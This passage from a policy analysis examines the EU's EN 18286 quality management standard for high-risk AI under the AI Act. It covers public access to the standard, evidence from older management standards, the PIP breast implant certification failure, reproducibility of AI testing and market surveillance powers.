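The organisations that took part have not rejected the system. ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and the approval notice carried by CEN-CENELEC promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. That promise overstates what the standard does, since it sets no level of safety or fairness. ANEC is more critical of the procedure. *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation*, its factsheet on the coming reform, warns that fast-tracking may weaken participation and consensus. It asks for stable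 funding, and for the EU to decide when international work is suitable for harmonised standards.

ETUC has concentrated on who gets to take part. With SBS, it proposed the inclusiveness task group that JTC 21 set up in January 2023, and an ETUC representative has chaired the group since then. After the questionnaire of March 2025, the group proposed measures to make the work more inclusive. Both the measures and the questionnaire results are on the closed platform. Trade unions have a particular stake in EN 18286 because employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, and the standard places consultation with workers in a non-binding annex.

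### What the standard costs and who may read it

CEN and CENELEC leave the sale of their standards to the national bodies, which set their own prices. DIN sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80, which is a minor expense for a provider but a larger one for a rejected job applicant or a local union branch that wants to know what the maker of a hiring program was supposed to do. EN 18286 is one of at least eight standards planned for the Act, and eight at that price would cost about €1,200.

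#### The Public.Resource.Org judgment

The right to read harmonised standards without paying comes from a case that began in 2018, when two non-profits, the American Public.Resource.Org and the Irish Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four CEN standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interests, including its copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

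On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in case C-588/21 P. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what a rule says if it protects them or they have to follow it. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards.

The judgment concerned the EU's law on access to documents, under which people ask an institution for a document it holds. It did not end the sale of standards or require anyone to publish them online. CEN and CENELEC still maintain that others may reproduce a standard only under their distribution policy, subject to what the Court decided. The access law leaves copyright intact, so a company that obtains EN 18286 through an access request could study it but would probably need a licence to distribute it to its staff.

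#### Access to EN 18286

The European Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, because it has no legal effect before then. EN 18286 was cited on 14 October.

By the Commission's own reasoning, anyone who lives in the EU should now be able to read EN 18286 free of charge by asking the Commission for it. The Commission normally has fifteen working days to answer and can extend the period once, but an answer can take longer. Corporate Europe Observatory waited from 12 May to 28 August 2025 to hear that the Commission did not have the documents. The Commission is unlikely to give that answer about EN 18286, because it has just reviewed the standard.

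Because the Commission draws the line at citation, people gain the right to read the final text free of charge only when they can no longer influence it. Until then, outsiders depend on the public enquiry. After the enquiry on EN 18286, the committee revised the text in private, and outsiders next saw it when it went on sale. The Commission's position is legally tidy, but it does little to help someone find out why a clause was weakened or who asked for the change.

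#### What the reform could change

The proposal of 6 October 2026 for a new Standardisation Regulation addresses several of these complaints. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. She lists access to harmonised standards and uncertainty about their legal status among the problems that led to the revision, and describes new requirements on transparency and inclusivity.

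The interest groups have started lobbying for changes. ANEC wants "controlled read-only access" to harmonised standards, a compromise that would let people read a standard on screen while the standards bodies keep selling usable copies. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which SBS published with two other business organisations on 3 December, supports the aims of the reform but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

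## Does a quality management system make AI systems safer?

No outcome data exist for EN 18286. The standard has been available to companies only since July 2026, and the duty it supports does not apply before December 2027. The nearest evidence, from older management standards, suggests a moderate benefit at companies that outside auditors visit regularly, but the AI Act does not require such visits for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III.

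EN 18286 governs how a provider works, so conformity with it does not show that a system is safe. A hiring-software firm that sets its own test limits could follow every procedure and still sell a program that ranks applicants badly.

It is less clear whether providers that follow the standard build safer systems than they otherwise would. Article 17 requires a quality management system anyway, so these providers should be compared with ones that design their own. The standard therefore probably has a smaller effect than Article 17 as a whole.

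### Process rules and performance rules

A performance rule sets a required result, such as a noise limit of 70 decibels for a food slicer, and whoever writes it has to know the product and what people will tolerate. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general AI standard cannot set such limits for every sector. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation software would be unacceptable in software that helps doctors diagnose patients. They want general standards to define methods and evidence, and sector-specific standards to add the limits.

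Process rules also work better than a single test at launch when a product changes. Providers update their models and incoming customer data shifts, so passing a test at launch is weak evidence of how the product performs a year later. A rule requiring the provider to test every new version still applies. If something goes wrong, the records show who approved the version and on what evidence.

Critics of process rules argue that a company can produce the paperwork without changing how it works. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that organisations often adopt management standards to look legitimate, and some adopt them only superficially.

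CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a provider that plans little and does all of it would count as effective. The draft partly corrects for this by requiring the quality system to be effective in meeting the law, but where the law says only "appropriate", the main test is again the provider's own plan. If a provider sets a limit for a recruitment program, an auditor can easily confirm that the limit exists and that the program met it, but would need to know a good deal about recruitment to judge whether the limit is too lenient.

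The two sides may have different companies in mind. EN 18286 would change little at a careful provider, which already does most of what the standard requires, or at a cynical one, which will write the documents and ignore them. It should help most at companies that want to do the work properly but have no method for it, which probably include many small software firms.

### Evidence from older management standards

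*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Their injury rates also fell slightly, according to the literature review by Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues.

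ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a large fall in injuries would have been surprising. The study measured what happened to the companies and their workers, but not whether the companies' products became safer for customers, which is the effect that matters for EN 18286.

OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, is a closer parallel. Like EN 18286, it prescribes procedures but does not set a required level of safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The records came from ten certification bodies and covered just over 1,300 certifications, according to *The Future in Focus*, a page by LRQA, which sells such certificates.

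Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers therefore matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. But matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. If a new manager who cared about safety both applied for the certificate and repaired the machines, some of the reduction would be due to the manager rather than the certification.

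The Spanish evidence is weaker. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues used a national survey in which interviewers asked managers about accidents over the previous two years. It covered 1,898 companies with the OHSAS certificate and 3,249 without.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, with a rate more than twelve times as high at certified companies. This does not show that certification caused more deaths, because companies in dangerous sectors were more likely to seek it, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot separate that tendency from the effect of the standard. The researchers concluded that certification was only loosely related to better safety. The smaller studies they review also conflict. For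 example, accidents fell after certification in a study of 149 Spanish firms but not in one of four Colombian petrochemical companies.

The US study deserves the most weight because it compares changes over time and uses government injury data. But its 20% figure is probably too optimistic for EN 18286, because a hiring-software provider that assesses itself has no outside auditor. Certification auditors read documents, interview staff, inspect the workplace and return every year, according to the US Department of Labor's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*.

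The people harmed are also different. When a worker is injured, the employer loses working days and often pays compensation, and everyone on the site knows about the accident. When software wrongly rejects a job applicant, its provider loses nothing directly, and the applicant may never learn what happened. The provider therefore has less reason than the employer to make its procedures work, and less information about whether they do.

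### The PIP breast implant fraud

A product can fail even when its maker's quality system has official approval, as happened with silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical silicone, according to *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, by the legal scholars Verbruggen and van Leeuwen. The managers kept the industrial silicone out of the company's books and falsified invoices so that its medical silicone purchases looked normal.

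Health authorities later found that PIP had used the industrial gel in 75% of its implants (Medical Xpress, 2013). More than 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants, according to *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants* (Medical Xpress, 2013). SCENIHR, an EU scientific committee on health risks, cites reports that the implants ruptured more often and earlier than other silicone implants (*Preliminary Opinion on the safety of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP)*, 2013).

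EU law required an outside assessment, and PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. Under the medical devices directive, notified bodies had to presume that a quality system complied with the law if it implemented the relevant harmonised standards. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. TÜV Rheinland says in *PIP breast implants* that it certified PIP's quality management system, as the law required, and never tested the implants themselves.

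The warning came from plastic surgeons outside the quality system, who reported an unusual number of ruptures. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt.

Testing a few implants would probably have been enough to expose the problem. If three in four implants contained the wrong gel, the chance that five picked at random would all contain the right one was about one in a thousand (0.25^5). This assumes that a laboratory can tell the gels apart and that the inspector, not the manufacturer, picks the implants. Advance notice of a visit would also let a company control what the inspector sees.

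#### What the EU Court decided in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Her argument is doubtful because the invoices were falsified. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court what the directive required of a notified body.

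The EU Court ruled in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through business records. But the body had to act with due diligence, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The Court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect patients, but that national law determines whether a patient can claim damages from a careless notified body.

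Schmitt lost in June 2017 because the German court found she had not shown that TÜV knew, or should have known, about the fraud before she received her implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen see a problem here, because a certifier that makes only announced visits is very unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to do more.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, partly because it had not reacted to findings about PIP by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2000. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015. In 2018 France's Court of Cassation said that TÜV had "an obligation of vigilance" over products it certifies, according to Medical Xpress (2018). The Paris Court of Appeal then dismissed the claims of many plaintiffs, according to TÜV Rheinland's own *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The company's *Decisions of the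 French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* notes that French criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud.

#### How the law changed

In September 2013 the Commission told notified bodies to carry out unannounced factory audits at random and to check whether manufacturers had substituted raw materials. The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation turned most of what Schmitt had asked for into law. It requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, take samples of the product, and check that the quantity of raw material matches the number of devices made.

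In December 2025, the Commission proposed loosening these rules. The proposal would limit unannounced audits to cases with a specific cause, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025). Osborne Clarke says it would also replace systematic sampling with risk-based surveillance. These changes would bring the law back towards the position in *Schmitt*, where a notified body had to do more only after a warning sign. The German courts found that TÜV had received no such warning.

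#### The lesson for AI providers

PIP's managers were criminals, and a quality management system cannot detect falsified records. Most providers of AI systems will be honest, so their quality systems may still be useful. But the PIP case shows that records and product can diverge for years if no outsider examines the product.

With AI this can also happen without fraud. For example, if a supplier replaces the language model inside a program and the provider overlooks the change, the test records would be genuine but describe a different program from the one in use.

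A hiring-software firm faces less scrutiny before sale than the implant maker PIP did, because it assesses itself. The first outsider to test its program may be a customer or a market surveillance authority. But software is easier to test than implants. An inspector has to cut an implant open, but can run thousands of made-up job applications through a program overnight. The results are only useful if the inspector tests the same version that customers use.

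### Whether different testers get the same result

Outside testing helps only if two competent testers reach roughly the same verdict. Bisconti and Galisai explain why that is difficult for AI. Many models involve chance, so the same input can produce different outputs. Engineers can suppress this variation by fixing the random starting values, software and hardware, but then the test conditions differ from the conditions customers use the system in. A model can also score well on a benchmark by picking up superficial patterns, and a small change in the data can sharply reduce its performance.

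One proposal is to define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, instead of requiring identical outputs. A tester would first measure the system under fixed conditions, then vary them as real use would and report how much the results change. Providers would supply a test environment that outsiders can run, and important figures would come with confidence intervals.

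For hiring software, this would mean comparing shortlisting rates instead of individual rankings. Suppose a provider reports that its program shortlists women at 0.84 times the rate for men, and an authority repeats the test twice and gets 0.82 and 0.85. The program may have ranked some individuals differently each time, but the ratio is stable and all three results are above the provider's limit of 0.8. If the authority got 0.74 after merely changing the layout of the applications, the reported figure would be unreliable even if the provider had reported it honestly.

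The draft of EN 18286 covers part of this. It requires providers to make their tests reproducible by specifying the conditions, but it doesn't set limits on how much the results may vary. Those are left to the unfinished standards on accuracy, robustness and bias. The proposal is also untried, since the white paper includes no measurements to support it. A better test would be to send one AI system to several laboratories and compare their conclusions.

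The number of serious incidents that providers report could be a misleading measure of EN 18286's effect, because providers with good monitoring find and report more of them. Reported incidents could rise even if the standard made AI systems safer. Authorities could measure the effect more reliably by testing randomly chosen products from providers that follow the standard and providers that do not, although careful companies may again be the first to adopt it.

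### How far the rest of the Act fills the gap

Defenders of EN 18286 can fairly say that it was not designed to work alone. Providers must also meet the AI Act's essential requirements, so a provider with orderly procedures still breaches Article 15 if its AI system is too inaccurate.

How much this helps depends on the requirement. Even without a standard, an authority can object to unclear instructions for use or to a program that shortlists no women. In less extreme cases, the provider can defend its own way of measuring accuracy or bias, at least until the missing standards are finished.

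Authorities can also test products. Under Article 74 of the Act as adopted in 2024, market surveillance authorities can access a provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can demand the source code if other ways of checking have proved insufficient. EN 18286 helps because it requires the provider to link each version of its system to the test evidence. An inspector can then repeat the provider's test to check the result, which is much quicker than designing a new one.

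These powers matter only if authorities have the staff to use them, and some member states were late even in setting up their authorities. If an authority could test 20 of the 1,000 high-risk systems on its market each year, a provider would face a 2% annual chance of a test.

Inspecting one site can affect a company's other sites, but the effect is small. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* examines inspections that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, assigned at random between 2001 and 2010. One additional inspection reduced the rate of injuries involving days off work by 2.2% at the same company's other sites over the following four years.

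An authority with few inspectors would benefit from choosing some of the systems it tests at random. If it tested only after complaints, it would rarely test hiring software, because most rejected applicants cannot tell that a program was at fault.
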